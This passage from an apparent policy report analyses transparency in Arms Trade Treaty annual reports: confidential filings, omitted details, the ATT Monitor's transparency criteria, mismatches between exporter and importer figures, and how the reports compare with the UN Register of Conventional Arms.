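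The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks. It represents about 40 of the 42 states, and 27 of those qualify simply because they alternated or switched between public and confidential treaty reports. The other 13 are more interesting. They have never published a treaty report, so they must have reported to the UN register instead, which means at least 13 of the 15 governments with only confidential treaty reports have at some point reported their arms trade publicly. But the Stimson Center sets no time limit, so a single public report from many years ago is enough. A state may have reported publicly when it faced little danger and have consistent reasons to keep its reports confidential when the danger grows.

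The 19 states with both kinds of report for the same year are harder to explain away. Their number has been growing:

| Date of count | States with at least one confidential report | Of these, also reported publicly to the UN register for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 35 | 10 (29%) |
| March 2024 | 39 | 14 (36%) |
| August 2025 | 42 | 19 (45%) |

These are running totals, which can only go up as years of reporting accumulate, so their growth is weak evidence that governments have become more inconsistent. The level matters more, because it shows that nearly half of the governments that have ever filed a confidential report under the treaty have also published figures for at least one year that they reported on confidentially.

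That does not quite prove that the figures were the same. The treaty obliges states to report on small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and machine guns, whereas the UN register only invites them to. A government whose tank purchases are widely known but whose rifle purchases are not could reasonably publish its UN report and restrict its treaty report. It could also give only totals to the UN register and the details to the treaty's members. The report to the register may also come from a different ministry, with different habits and a different view of what is secret. The Stimson Center's factsheets do not compare the contents of the two reports, and outsiders cannot do so because one report in each pair is confidential.

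Still, these overlaps weaken the idea that confidential reports generally contain secrets. For many of those 19 states, it is more likely that two offices filled in two forms and no one compared them, or that someone ticked a box by mistake. The overlaps are not evidence against the other 23 states, some of which may have excellent reasons for confidentiality.

### One question on the form

Until the States Parties revised the reporting form in 2021, governments marked whether their report "is available only to States Parties". They now mark whether it "may be made publicly available". The Stimson Center's *The Use and Impact of the Revised ATT Reporting Templates* (2024) suggested that the new wording may encourage more governments to publish. The revised form also came with more guidance on the difference between public and confidential reports.

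The wording could matter because officials fill in forms quickly. An official who ticked "yes" in every box restricted the report on the old form but publishes it on the new one. The change should therefore have made some reports public where governments had been restricting them by accident. Blank answers might have the opposite effect because, read literally, a blank did not restrict the report on the old form but does not permit publication on the new one.

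Two comparisons of the confidential share before and after the reporting form's wording changed point in opposite directions, and neither isolates the effect of the wording. Under the old wording, the share rose by 27 points in five years to a peak of 35% for reports on 2020, the last due on the old form. It has since fallen by five points, which favours the new wording. The averages favour the old wording, since about 21% of the reports on 2015 to 2020 are confidential, compared with about 31% of those on 2021 to 2025.

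The rise in confidential reporting would probably have stopped whatever the reporting form asked. More than half of the rise came from governments whose first report was confidential, and first reports became rare just as the rise stopped. The total number of reports filed levelled off at about 80 a year after 2020.

The year a report covers also doesn't always show which version of the form was in use when it was submitted. Paraguay's report on 2020, for instance, dates from 2025. Of the reports on 2020 that arrived by autumn 2021, nearly all of which predate the new form, 29% were confidential. Of those that arrived later, when the new form was in circulation, more than half were. The late reports come from different governments, so this doesn't mean that the new question made anyone more secretive, but it is no sign of the hoped-for effect.

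Between the change in the reporting form and June 2024, governments filed 163 public annual reports and 79 confidential ones. The Stimson Center found that 103 of the public reports used the revised form, 27 used an older version, 22 came from the online tool and 11 were in some other format. It could not see the confidential reports, so it could not tell which form they used. Outsiders therefore cannot work out whether governments using the revised form publish their reports more often than those using an older one.

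Individual states' histories offer little support either. Greece kept restricting its reports for two years after the change, and when it resumed publishing, it sent a copy of its UN register report for 2024, a form that has no such question. Finland and Paraguay began restricting their reports after the change.

The reworded question does seem to explain two small cases. The Maldives has published only its report for 2021, and Cyprus only its report for 2022. Those were the first two reporting years under the new form, and both governments returned to confidential reporting the year after. Officials used to ticking "yes" to keep a report private may have done the same on the new form without reading it, published by accident, and corrected the mistake the next year. This is a guess, and a deliberate experiment with openness would produce the same pattern.

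The Secretariat could settle most of this. It receives every report, and its breakdown of the 70 reports on 2025 by type of form already includes the confidential ones. It could publish the same breakdown for each year since 2021, listing public and confidential reports separately, without revealing anything about any state's arms trade. Researchers could then follow the governments that moved from the old form to the new one and see whether they changed their answer.

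## What do the public reports leave out?

About half of the published reports omit at least one basic detail: the partner country, the quantity, the exact type of weapon, or whether the figures refer to deliveries or only licences.

### One line of a report

The Arms Trade Treaty's standard form, the *Annual Reporting Template* (2021), has matching tables for exports and imports. Each line has nine columns: the category of weapon, two boxes to tick for authorised or actual transfers, the number of items, their value, the final importing country, the country of origin if the exporter did not make the weapons, a description, and comments. Under guidance from the treaty's working group, the minimum is the partner country and either the number of items or their value. The description and comments are optional. According to Stohl and Bramlett, the form has a value column so that governments can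 withhold a sensitive quantity and still report the transfer.

The Dutch foreign ministry's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* for 2023 has a layout similar to the UN register's. One line in its export table lists the category (armoured combat vehicles), the importer (Jordan), the number exported (52), the country of origin (the United States) and the model (YPR-765). The next line lists a single YPR-806, also for Jordan.

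A line can hold little more detail than that. It covers one category of weapon, one partner country and one year. It doesn't give the vehicles' serial numbers, the month of delivery, the army unit that received them or the base where they are now. If ten YPR-765s turned up in another country in 2027, nobody could tell from the reports whether they were among the 52. The system doesn't provide for *item-level records*, which are entries for single identified objects with their model, serial number, holder and location.

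The form's optional description can change how readers interpret an export. One government's completed form lists two battle tanks, a Leopard AS1 for the United Kingdom and a General Lee for the United States, valued at $180,000. The General Lee is a Second World War design, so the buyer was more likely a collector or a museum than an army. Without the description, readers would see only that one battle tank was exported to the United States.

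Most governments describe at least some of their weapons. Of the 2024 reports that were public by October 2025, 22 listed exports of major weapons (the seven heavier categories, from tanks to missiles), and 19 of those included a description in at least one category. For small arms and light weapons, 20 of 35 reports did. Only four of the 22 governments gave a country of origin for any major weapon. Romania entered its own name in that column for the weapons it had made. In other reports, a blank can mean either that the exporter made the weapons or that it did not say who did.

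### The records that stay at home

Governments should hold more detail than they report. Article 12 of the treaty requires every member to keep records of the export licences it issues or of its actual exports for at least ten years. It encourages members to record the quantity, value, and model or type of the arms, the transfers they authorised and those they made, the exporting, importing and transit countries, and the end users. It does not mention serial numbers. The treaty's reporting form has no column for end users or transit countries, so a government that wants to disclose them has to use the comments.

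Article 13 requires governments to report their imports, but Article 12 only encourages them to keep import records. Many of the states that have never filed a report are small importers, so the treaty does not require them to keep the records they would need. Their backlog is also harder to clear because the required records need only be kept for ten years. Since the end of 2025, governments have been free to discard their export records from 2015, and eight states still owed a report for that year in August 2026.

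Some governments publish more at home than in their treaty reports, which don't have to cover refused licences or weapons in transit. Costa and Holtom give the example of the Netherlands, whose yearly report on its export policy covers the licences it refused, with the destination, the recipient, the end user, the goods and the reason. Romania's national report covers weapons that passed through the country, with their origin, destination and type. Norway and France told the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting that their yearly reports to parliament include refusals too.

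### Blanks and totals

Stohl and Bramlett read 50 governments' public reports on 2024, and 15 of those governments said they had withheld information. Fourteen did so by ticking a box on the form. The Netherlands used the UN register's form, which has no such box, and said in its comments that it had withheld information. Fifteen is a minimum, because governments don't have to declare an omission, and Canada, Greece and the United Kingdom also used the form without the box. A tick applies to the whole report, so it doesn't show which part is incomplete.

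Six northern European reports on 2024 show how varied the gaps are:

| Country | What readers can see | What the government left out |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | How many small arms it exported and imported | All partner countries, descriptions and comments, as in every earlier report |
| Norway | Several exports of major weapons to "multiple states" | Which states |
| Sweden | How many armoured vehicles, artillery pieces and combat aircraft it exported | Their value; for imports of major weapons, everything except the general type |
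| Denmark | Which countries could receive the armoured vehicles it licensed for export | How many each country could receive |
| Belgium | Exports of AIM-9M Sidewinder missiles to Ukraine | How many |
| Netherlands | Exports of F-16 combat aircraft, air-defence systems and heavy machine guns to Ukraine | How many |

Of the 35 exporters, only Iceland named no buyers. Iceland, Costa Rica, Guyana, Mexico and Panama named no supplier for any of their imports. Mexico's report does, however, give the make, type, model and calibre of every small arm the country exported.

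A rival army planning for a war would want to know how many weapons were exported, but a reader checking whether a government is keeping the treaty needs to know which country received them. The treaty's bans and risk assessments depend on who receives the weapons and what they are likely to do with them. When Norway reports exports to "multiple states", nobody outside the government can ask whether it should have refused one of them. Norway is much more open about its imports. Stohl and Bramlett list it among the governments that gave both the number and the value of their imports in detail.

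Governments also choose whether to report the number of weapons or their value. Of the 35 that published exports, 27 gave numbers and eight gave a mixture of numbers and values. Sweden gave the number of its major weapons but classified the price, which protects a commercial secret. For the unmanned combat aircraft it sent to Ukraine, Australia gave the value but not the number, which protects a military secret. Readers cannot work out the number from the value unless they know the price of each item, since the same sum could buy a few large drones or many small ones.

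Governments most often report totals instead of details for small arms. Costa and Holtom looked at ten years of reports and found seven governments that always aggregate small-arms figures in their public reports. Another 17 have done so at least once after previously giving separate figures. About 74 governments have ever published a report, so roughly a third of them have aggregated at some point. In 2024, Botswana gave "various" as the source of its imports, and Denmark and Norway gave "multiple states" as the buyers of many of their exports. Ireland, Jamaica, Malta and Sweden listed their buyers for some or all weapons without saying how many went to each.

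Reports from the same ten years also contain a good deal of detail. Costa and Holtom counted 49 governments that have given the model or type of small arms at least once, and 34 that have given the end use or end user at least once. In 2025, a UN expert group recommended that governments include the model or type of small arms in their reports to the UN register.

Some of the largest omissions are not marked in the reports. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, ranked it tenth in the world for small-arms imports by value in 2020. Its reports for those years still counted as submitted. The UK added imports of major weapons in its 2022 report, but did not add small arms until its 2024 report.

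The Czech Republic did explain why it left out imports from other EU countries, saying that those countries' export tables already contain them. But the public cannot see some of those tables, because five EU members, including neighbouring Slovakia, restricted access to their reports on 2024.

### Licences mixed with deliveries

A figure means little until readers know whether it counts licences or deliveries. Most governments tick one of the two boxes, but the answers differ from country to country and sometimes within a single report. Stohl and Bramlett sorted the public reports on 2024 as follows:

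| Type of transfer | Governments reporting | Authorised | Actual | Some of each | Not indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of major weapons | 22 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Exports of small arms and light weapons | 35 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Imports of major weapons | 23 | 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Imports of small arms and light weapons | 44 | 8 | 27 | 5 | 4 |

A report can include both authorised and actual exports and still be clear if it shows which is which. Belgium marked each of its major exports as authorised or actual, and Denmark gave separate quantities for the armoured vehicles it had licensed and those it had delivered. The United Kingdom made only a general remark that the data in its report "reflects both actual and authorised transfers of arms", so readers cannot tell which kind any particular line records.

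Germany reported deliveries for its major weapons but licences for its small arms. It noted that its licences set maximum quantities, may run for more than a year and may be extended. So its small-arms figure for 2024 is the most its companies could ship, over a period that readers don't know. It can't be meaningfully added to Spain's figure, which counts deliveries.

### Weapons for Ukraine

At least five governments withheld details of weapons they had sent to Ukraine: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland. The amount they withheld varied widely.

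Belgium reported sending Sidewinder air-to-air missiles and withheld only the number, "for security reasons". The Netherlands did the same for its F-16s, air-defence systems and machine guns, citing its security regulations. Denmark and Australia left the number of items blank in some of their Ukraine entries without explanation. Australia also left out the value in a few cases.

Poland's report notes that its data "do not include donations to Ukraine". It also notes that it leaves out imports of "certain categories" of major weapons. The only imports it lists are small arms and light weapons, although Poland has been receiving tanks and howitzers from South Korea since 2022. Without these notes, a reader would have no reason to think anything was missing.

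Belgium's approach seems better. Russia knows that Ukraine has Sidewinders, but the number would show its planners how long Ukraine can keep firing them. Withholding only the number protects most of the sensitive information and still leaves a public record of the transfer. In a statement, Belgium asked the treaty's other members to publish their reports where possible and to use Article 13(3) to withhold specific data where they must. Stohl and Bramlett also recommend that governments decide case by case, and consider giving a value or a general type where they cannot give a number.

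The Dutch have not always withheld these quantities. Their report on 2023 lists 36 armoured combat vehicles for Ukraine. Either their rules treat aircraft, missiles and machine guns as more sensitive than armoured vehicles, or the rules became stricter in 2024.

In its report, Portugal left the column for the importing country empty for its exports of major weapons but wrote "Donation to Ukraine" in the comments for each of them. A program that collects data only from that column would miss the destination.

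Missile numbers were sensitive long before this war. Sweden left them out of its entries in the UN register for decades without a public explanation, then explained the practice to the treaty's working group. The usual argument for this secrecy is that a rival can count tanks and ships from satellite images but cannot count missiles in a depot. The same argument applies to the buyer's stock, so a buyer may have reason to ask its supplier not to publish the numbers even when the supplier has no reason of its own to withhold them.

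### Five criteria

The ATT Monitor project grades a report as *meaningfully transparent* if it meets all five of the criteria that Alexandra Marksteiner listed at the August 2026 launch, which the United Nations transcribed:

1. The government makes the report public.
2. It breaks its transfers down by type of weapon, so that readers can tell rifles from revolvers.
3. It names its trading partners.
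4. It indicates whether the figures are authorised or actual transfers.
5. It gives the number of items or their financial value.

For 2024, 26 governments passed, the smallest share since reporting began. The project puts that share at 23%. Control Arms describes it as a share of States Parties, but 23% matches 26 of the 113 states that owed a report on 2024. Twenty-six is 22% of the 118 members in August 2026 and 34% of the 77 reports filed by the project's cut-off.

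The comparison with 2015 is less certain, because Marksteiner's statement that "almost half of reports" were meaningfully transparent then could refer to the 61 reports due or the 53 filed. If it refers to reports due, about 29 governments passed, and the share has since halved. If it refers to reports filed, about 25 passed, and the share has since fallen to about a third. Either way, the number of passing governments has changed little, to 26 for 2024, although nearly twice as many states now owe a report.

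The 2024 score may also rise a little. Andrea Edoardo Varisco, who leads the project, said at the launch that it updates its scores for earlier years as late reports come in.

A report can pass the test and still be incomplete. When a journalist asked about Europe, Marksteiner named seven countries there as among the world's most transparent reporters: the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic, Romania, Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece. Four of them (the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria) are among the 15 governments that said they had withheld information. The Czech Republic left out its EU imports. The criteria apply only to the lines that a government publishes, so omitted lines are not graded. This could give governments a perverse incentive to omit transfers, because a transfer listed without a number looks worse than one that isn't listed. The Netherlands does well despite its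 missing quantities, though, so the project evidently allows for some gaps.

The criteria also don't suit a government with nothing to declare. Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone published nil reports for both exports and imports in 2024. These reports may be the most complete of all, even though they have no weapons, partners or quantities to list.

Control Arms told the August 2026 conference that, in the same year, more governments than in 2023 broke down their transfers by specific type of weapon, and more distinguished authorised from actual transfers. The overall score fell even though these are two of its five criteria. This is possible because a government has to meet all five at once. One that starts marking its figures as actual deliveries but also starts writing "multiple states" instead of naming its partners improves on one criterion and still fails. The fall therefore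 probably comes from the other criteria, such as naming partners or publishing the report at all.

The project also found 16 governments that went beyond the minimum. Peru, whose diplomat chaired the treaty's working group in 2026, had the most consistently detailed report. It gave the number and value of each import, with the supplier, the country of origin and the make or model, and named end users or the companies that bought the weapons in the comments. Openness was easier for Peru because it had no exports to report in 2024, and so no foreign customers to protect. But it marked its small-arms imports as both authorised and actual, without saying which were which.

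### From 113 reports to 26

By February 2026, governments had filed 77 reports for 2024 and restricted 24 of them, leaving 53 public. Costa and Holtom's count of 53 is higher than the 50 public reports that Stohl and Bramlett read because Costa and Holtom counted later.

| Stage | Reports on 2024 | Share of the previous stage | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | 113 | | |
| Filed | 77 | 68% | 36 |
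| Public | 53 | 69% | 24 |
| Meaningfully transparent | 26 | 49% | 27 |

Multiplying the three shares gives 23%, the ATT Monitor's figure. Of the 87 reports not included in that 23%, 36 had not arrived, 24 were confidential, and 27 were public but did not meet the other criteria. By August 2026, Nijs had counted one more report on 2024, which would change the table very little.

Late reports do not count against a government here, since they can still be meaningfully transparent. The chain, like the reporting rate, counts every state equally, however much it trades.

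The same calculation for 2015 helps explain the fall since then. Governments were due to file 61 reports for that year, filed 53 and published 49, so 80% of the reports due became public. For 2024, 47% did. The share of public reports that passed the ATT Monitor's test fell much less, from between 51% and 59% to 49%. If governments had filed and published their 2024 reports at the 2015 rates, and 49% of the public reports had still passed, about 39% of the reports due would have been public and passed the test.

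Most of the decline comes from reports that governments either never submitted or restricted. Marksteiner said at the launch that reporting was "becoming less detailed on average". That is probably true of the public reports as well, but it accounts for less of the decline.

However, the reports that are already public have the most room for improvement. If all 36 missing reports arrived, and governments published and detailed them at current rates, the number of meaningfully transparent reports would rise from 26 to about 38. Publishing the 24 confidential reports would also raise it to about 38, assuming that about half of them qualified. Completing the 27 thin public reports would raise it to 53. Not all of them can be completed, because up to four may be nil reports and others lack figures that a government has good reason to withhold. But many need only a country in place of "various",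 or a tick in one of two boxes.

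## Who uses the reports, and can anyone check them?

No one outside the government that wrote an annual report is responsible for checking it. Outsiders can check some public figures by comparing the exporter's figures with the importer's, but they seldom find both. There is little evidence that governments read one another's reports, so most of the known readers are researchers and campaigners.

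### What the Secretariat may do

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), the British government's printed text, lists the Secretariat's five tasks in Article 18. The Secretariat receives and distributes the reports, keeps a list of national contact officials, matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, supports the Conference, and performs "other duties" that the Conference assigns. None of these tasks lets it question a government about a figure or correct a mistake. The Secretariat also answers to the States Parties, whose reports it would be checking.

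Under the "other duties" clause, the Conference could probably tell the Secretariat to compare reports without a treaty amendment, but it has not yet done so. In its account of its work in 2025 and 2026, the ATT Secretariat lists posting reports, sending reminders and preparing an online course on annual reporting, but no checks on what the reports contain. The closest proposal is to add validation checks and clear error messages to the online reporting tool. At least half of the governments that answered a Secretariat survey in 2026 thought these would make the tool more useful, though the checks could catch an empty column but not a false number.

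Governments have slightly more power to check. Under Article 8, an importing state may ask the exporter about its licences, and Article 7 requires the exporter to share "appropriate information" as far as its own laws allow. A third country has no such right. If two governments disagree about a report, they must consult under Article 19, but the dispute goes to arbitration or a court only if both agree.

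### Comparing the two ends of a trade

A *mirror comparison* checks an exporter's figures against the importer's figures for the same trade. If one country reports exporting 500 rifles to another, and the buyer reports importing 500 from the seller, each report supports the other. If the buyer reports 300, or nothing, the discrepancy needs explaining.

Most reported trades don't match when the exporter's and importer's reports are compared. Control Arms' *Statement at the Working Group on Transparency and Reporting* (2018) describes a comparison from the 2017 edition of the ATT Monitor, which covered small arms and light weapons reported by 17 countries. Only 6% of their 435 export entries, about 26, exactly matched the importer's entry.

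The next edition, *ATT Monitor Report 2018* (Dick, Hellendorf and colleagues, 2018), tried the comparison on a larger scale, using the exports and imports that States Parties had reported for 2016. It aimed to sort the discrepancies into types and help governments report better. Bromund (2018) reports in *The Failure of Conventional Arms Reporting Under the Arms Trade Treaty* that, of 1,923 transfers between States Parties, 172 had at least a partial match in the other country's report, and 31 of those matched exactly.

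Bromund, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, concluded that 98.4% of the reported transfers were "unreliable or unverifiable". Most of these were only unverifiable, because the other side had no matching entry for 1,751 of the transfers (91%). Those figures may still have been accurate. In the 141 partial matches, the two governments described the same trade differently. The comparison is much better evidence that entries are missing than that they are false.

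Missing reports explain only part of the low match rate. When Bromund wrote, governments had filed about 50 of the 75 reports due for 2016, and most of those were public. If missing reports were the only problem, about half of the transfers should have had a match, but only 9% did. In many cases, both governments probably reported, but one left the trade out or described it in a way that nobody could match.

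Both governments can also be honest and careful and still disagree. The biggest reason is that a seller may report what it licensed and a buyer what arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026), on the EU's arms exports, gives the value of the licences that each EU member issued in 2024 and, where the member supplied it, the value of its actual exports. The figures cover all military goods, a wider range than the treaty's annual reports:

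| Country | Licences issued in 2024 | Actual exports in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | €17.0 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Spain | €16.8 billion | €2.8 billion |
| Poland | €12.9 billion | €3.1 billion |
| Netherlands | €1.9 billion | €2.0 billion |
| Czech Republic | €1.5 billion | €3.7 billion |

Exports can exceed licences, as they did in the Czech Republic, because companies also deliver goods under licences from earlier years. Eight of the 27 members, including France and Germany, gave no export value.

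There are other innocent reasons for a mismatch:

- *Definitions.* The treaty sets a minimum definition for each type of weapon, and a country may go beyond it. One government may count hunting rifles as small arms while its trading partner counts only military ones.
- *Timing.* A ship that leaves in December and arrives in January puts the same weapons in two different reporting years.
- *Origin.* If the Netherlands sells American-made vehicles, the buyer may enter the United States as the source.
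- *Omissions.* The United Kingdom reported no imports for 2015 to 2021, so nobody could match another country's exports to it in those years.
- *Trade with non-members.* Jordan is outside the treaty and owes no report, so the 52 armoured vehicles that the Dutch reported sending there in 2023 have no other end to compare.

At the August 2026 launch that the United Nations transcribed, Marksteiner said that the ATT Monitor had counted 500,000 exports of major weapons in the public reports on 2024, but only 30,000 imports. For small arms and light weapons, it counted 1.8 million exports and around 600,000 imports. Marksteiner said this was because many of the world's largest arms importers are not members. Unused licences may also inflate the export totals.

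### How often are both ends on file?

This simple calculation is only an illustration of how quickly gaps in reporting add up. Suppose every trade is between two states that owe a report, and each state files independently with the same probability *p*. Then both states have filed in *p*² of trades, and at least one has filed in 1 − (1 − *p*)² of them. The three rates in the table are the shares of the reports due for 2024 that governments had filed, had published, and had published in enough detail to meet the ATT Monitor's five criteria.

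| Reports on 2024 | Rate (*p*) | Both ends | At least one end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 68% | 46% | 90% |
| Public | 47% | 22% | 72% |
| Meaningfully transparent | 23% | 5% | 41% |

The Secretariat could compare the exporter's and importer's reports for nearly half of trades, but that is not its job. Outsiders who need detailed reports from both sides could do so for about one trade in twenty, and for 59% of trades they would have no detailed report from either side.

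Neither assumption is realistic. States don't choose their trading partners at random, and those that file may trade mostly with one another, as European countries often do. If they traded only with one another, 68% of trades would have reports on file from both the exporter and the importer. If they traded as much as possible with states that don't file, the share would be 36%. Counting only the meaningfully transparent reports, the share would be 23% in the first case and zero in the second.

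Equal weighting is just as unrealistic, because a few exporters account for most of the trade. Suppose that the exporters behind 90% of the trade file their reports, but the importers behind only 50% of it do. Both sides would then have filed for 45% of the trade, about the same as before, but at least one side would have filed for 95%. This is probably closer to the truth, since none of the states that have never filed is a large exporter. Members' reports therefore probably cover more of their trade than the table suggests, but the share that can be checked by comparing both sides' reports is probably not much higher.

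### Do governments read one another's reports?

A confidential report can still be useful if other governments read it. A licensing officer may want to know what a buyer has been acquiring elsewhere, and a defence ministry may want to know what its neighbours are buying. But there is hardly any public evidence that governments read these reports. Neither the Secretariat's report on its work nor the working group's 2026 report gives a figure for how many governments open them.

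The members-only part of the treaty's website also contains an Information Exchange Platform, where officials can post documents and messages for one another. Members were already discussing improvements to it in 2018, but in 2026 the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting reported that the platform "has never been used for this purpose".

The ATT Secretariat surveyed the States Parties about the platform in early 2026 and reported the results in its *Assessment of the online reporting tool and the Information Exchange Platform* (2026). Twenty states had answered by March: ten from Europe, six from the Americas, three from Africa and one from Asia. Of the 18 that answered a question about access, ten had access to the platform, five knew of it but had no access, and three had never heard of it. Twelve gave one or more reasons for not using it. Seven didn't know what it was for, six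 were unaware of it, and three had technical difficulties.

Twenty replies is a small sample, and governments that answer a survey about the treaty's website are probably more engaged than those that don't. Even so, eight of the 18 could not have used the platform. The five without access may also be unable to read other members' confidential reports, which are in the same login-only part of the website, but this is a guess because the survey covered only the platform.

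Most respondents wanted to turn the platform into a larger portal with a searchable document library and notifications rather than close it, and most preferred to keep it restricted to members. The 2025 Conference had asked for recommendations so that the members could decide the platform's future in August 2026. The 2026 Conference instead noted "the need for further consultations" and asked for another update.

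The wider discussion of information exchange has also been limited. Before the working group's meeting in March 2026, the Chair invited delegations to submit practices or proposals for exchanging information under the treaty, and none did. At the meeting, only France made a proposal, which was to hold regional meetings about diversion (weapons reaching people who were not meant to have them).

Diversion is the one subject members seem willing to discuss privately. Their Diversion Information Exchange Forum, open to States Parties and signatories, met for the seventh time in August 2026, and several governments presented there, according to the ATT Secretariat. The Secretariat also held a regional meeting for experts in Brasília in June. These exchanges concern particular cases that officials who investigate smuggling can act on. An annual report, by contrast, gives a total for a calendar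 year and reaches other governments at least five months after that year ends.

Some governments already share information about arms sales in smaller groups. Members of the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange their licence refusals, so that a buyer turned down by one seller can't easily go to the next. Costa and Holtom suggest using the treaty's idle platform for refusals too, but they point out that governments share this information with states they trust. The treaty's 118 members, some of them rivals, are less likely to share it with each other.

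### Readers outside government

The ATT Monitor examines the public reports more thoroughly than anyone else. Each year it publishes a profile of every state that reports publicly, with good practices and suggestions for the next report. It also runs an online database, the Arms Transfers Dashboard, which has over 25,000 rows of data from 453 annual reports (Control Arms, 2025). Campaigners built it because the treaty's working group had discussed an official database but none was created. Officials can also use it to check what their own country has reported before.

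The dashboard takes its figures only from the treaty's reports, according to Control Arms' *Map of States Parties*. It is therefore useful for searching and comparing those reports, but not for finding trades that neither side reported.

Other researchers combine the reports with other sources. The Small Arms Survey's *Small Arms Trade Transparency Barometer* (2018) uses them alongside customs statistics, national reports and UN data to grade the main exporters of small arms on their openness. It found that the treaty reports contained export data that the other sources lacked.

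Journalists have found the reports harder to use. At the August 2026 launch, a reporter from the Spanish news agency asked why China and Brazil hadn't reported their exports. Marksteiner explained that both had reported confidentially, and that the ATT Monitor's map showed them in the same colour as countries that had filed nothing. The reporter then asked whether arms sales were rising. Marksteiner could say only that the project had captured slightly more transfers for 2024 than for the early 2020s. That rise could come from more trade, better reports, or one large exporter that began to publish.

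Parliaments mostly rely on documents other than the treaty reports. Norway's government sends its parliament a yearly white paper on arms exports, and the parliament holds public hearings with campaigners and industry before a full debate. In France, a parliamentary body that deals with arms export policy receives its own annual report. These documents also explain the government's policy, which a treaty report need not do. Nigeria told the working group that its parliament's involvement in arms transfers remains limited.

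The working group's Chair suggested a page for these national reports on the treaty's website, either open or restricted. The Conference asked the Secretariat to look into a page in the restricted area. If the Secretariat builds it there, governments will be posting documents that are already public at home to a page that requires a login.

Campaigners have gone to court over arms sales to Israel and Saudi Arabia. Varisco mentioned some of these cases at the launch, including an ongoing one in the Netherlands. The treaty helps such cases mainly through its rules on risk assessment, which give lawyers a standard to hold a government to. The annual reports may help prove that a sale happened, but they are limited as evidence. For example, they don't cover parts, so they would not show the F-35 components that the Netherlands stopped sending directly to Israel.

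The reports also do not show how a government reached its decision. Laura Boillot, who directs the campaign group Article 36, said at the launch that most governments explain little about how they weigh evidence of harm to civilians. A good report can show that a country sold howitzers to a government at war, but not whether the seller's licensing officials considered the risk to civilians.

### Are the reports worth having?

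Bromund also argues that the reports come too late to warn of a crisis. They arrive at the end of May at the earliest, when the transfers in them are between five and 17 months old. Bromund says campaigners start from wars already in the news and then use the reports to confirm that Western countries sold the weapons. Bromund also argues that governments willing to publish their arms sales don't need a treaty to do so, and that a treaty won't persuade the others.

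BICC (2016), the German peace research institute that published Bales and Mutschler's study, argued that a rapid build-up of weapons shown in the reports could give early warning of conflict, and that public reports could act as "a rudimentary system for verifying" whether members keep the treaty's rules. Because the reports appear after a delay, the early warning could work only for a build-up that takes several years. Verification depends on governments naming their buyers, and it lets readers question a sale but not stop it.

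Late reports have since weakened another of Bromund's arguments. In August 2018, the number of reports appeared to be falling as more states joined the treaty, from 51 for 2015 to 50 for 2016 and 48 for 2017. With the late reports included, the totals now rise each year from 2015 to 2017.

The main disagreement is over whether the treaty has prompted reports from countries that would not otherwise have filed them. The Stimson Center supports the treaty, but its *ATT Annual Reports in Review* (2018) took a similar view to Bromund's. It found that the treaty had "not provided an impetus for greater reporting", because the countries that filed were mostly those that already reported to the UN register.

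There is good evidence that treaty reports add information missing from the UN register, particularly on small arms. The Small Arms Survey found that Austria, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Liberia included small arms in their first treaty reports, having never reported them to the register (Global Initiative, 2017). Costa and Holtom count 58 States Parties that reported on small arms in the treaty's first round, compared with 23 countries that reported them to the register for the same year. Nine African states had reported small arms to the register at least once before 2015, and another eight have reported on them since the treaty took effect.

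The gap between 58 and 23 probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, since some governments may have stopped sending small-arms figures to the register once they had to include them in a treaty report. The African figures avoid that problem because they count countries that had never reported small arms. But some new reporters, like the Philippines and the Bahamas, don't add to what the public knows because they restrict their reports from the start.

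Some of the benefit may come from writing the reports rather than reading them. Wilton Park notes that the reports' perceived value is limited, and suggests presenting them to governments as a way to manage their own data better and get their ministries to work together. SIPRI researchers described an example to the working group in March 2026. They had helped Cameroon work out which offices held the data on its arms transfers and write a manual on how to compile it. The manual is public, in English and French, but Cameroon had not filed its report for 2024 by October 2025.

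## How do a public register and a confidential exchange compare?

Two older arrangements handle disclosure more simply than the Arms Trade Treaty does. The UN Register of Conventional Arms invites all UN members to report voluntarily and publishes what it receives. It now receives about as many reports a year as the treaty does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 mostly exporting states that confidentially exchange data on arms and sensitive technology. Outsiders do not know how well this exchange works.

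### The public register

The UN General Assembly set up the register in December 1991, the year a coalition fought Iraq, which had built up a huge arsenal from foreign suppliers. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, presents the register as a way to build trust, encourage restraint and give early warning.

States report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms by 31 May, the same deadline as the treaty's, on the previous year's exports and imports of seven types of heavy weapon. Since 2003 the UN has also invited them to report small arms and light weapons. They may add their military holdings and purchases from domestic manufacturers, which the treaty doesn't ask for. This information helps observers spot a build-up, because a country that makes its own tanks can double its fleet without importing any.

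Publication is fairly quick. The UN (2025) issued that year's 157-page compilation on 22 July, less than eight weeks after the deadline. An online database goes back to 1992.

According to UNODA, 175 states have reported at least once, but far fewer do so in any one year. In the early 2000s the register received more than 100 reports a year. Participation then fell a long way, and it has partly recovered since the reports on 2021. Nijs gave the August 2026 conference these counts, which combine the reports in the register's database with those posted only on UNODA's website:

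| Reporting year | Reports to the UN register | Reports under the treaty | Treaty reports passed on to the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 80 | 31 (39%) |
| 2022 | 79 | 80 | 35 (44%) |
| 2023 | 72 | 81 | 41 (51%) |
| 2024 | 76 | 78 | 41 (53%) |
| 2025 | 72 | 70 | 41 (59%) |

For 2025 the voluntary register has 72 reports, slightly more than the 70 under the treaty, which requires them. But the register is open to all 193 UN members, and 37% of them reported, while the treaty received 61% of the reports due.

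Late reports make the register's figures less certain, as they do the treaty's. UNODA's 2024 yearbook recorded a fall from 74 reporting states in 2023 to 65 in 2024. Those reports covered the previous calendar years, and the register now has 79 reports for 2022 and 72 for 2023.

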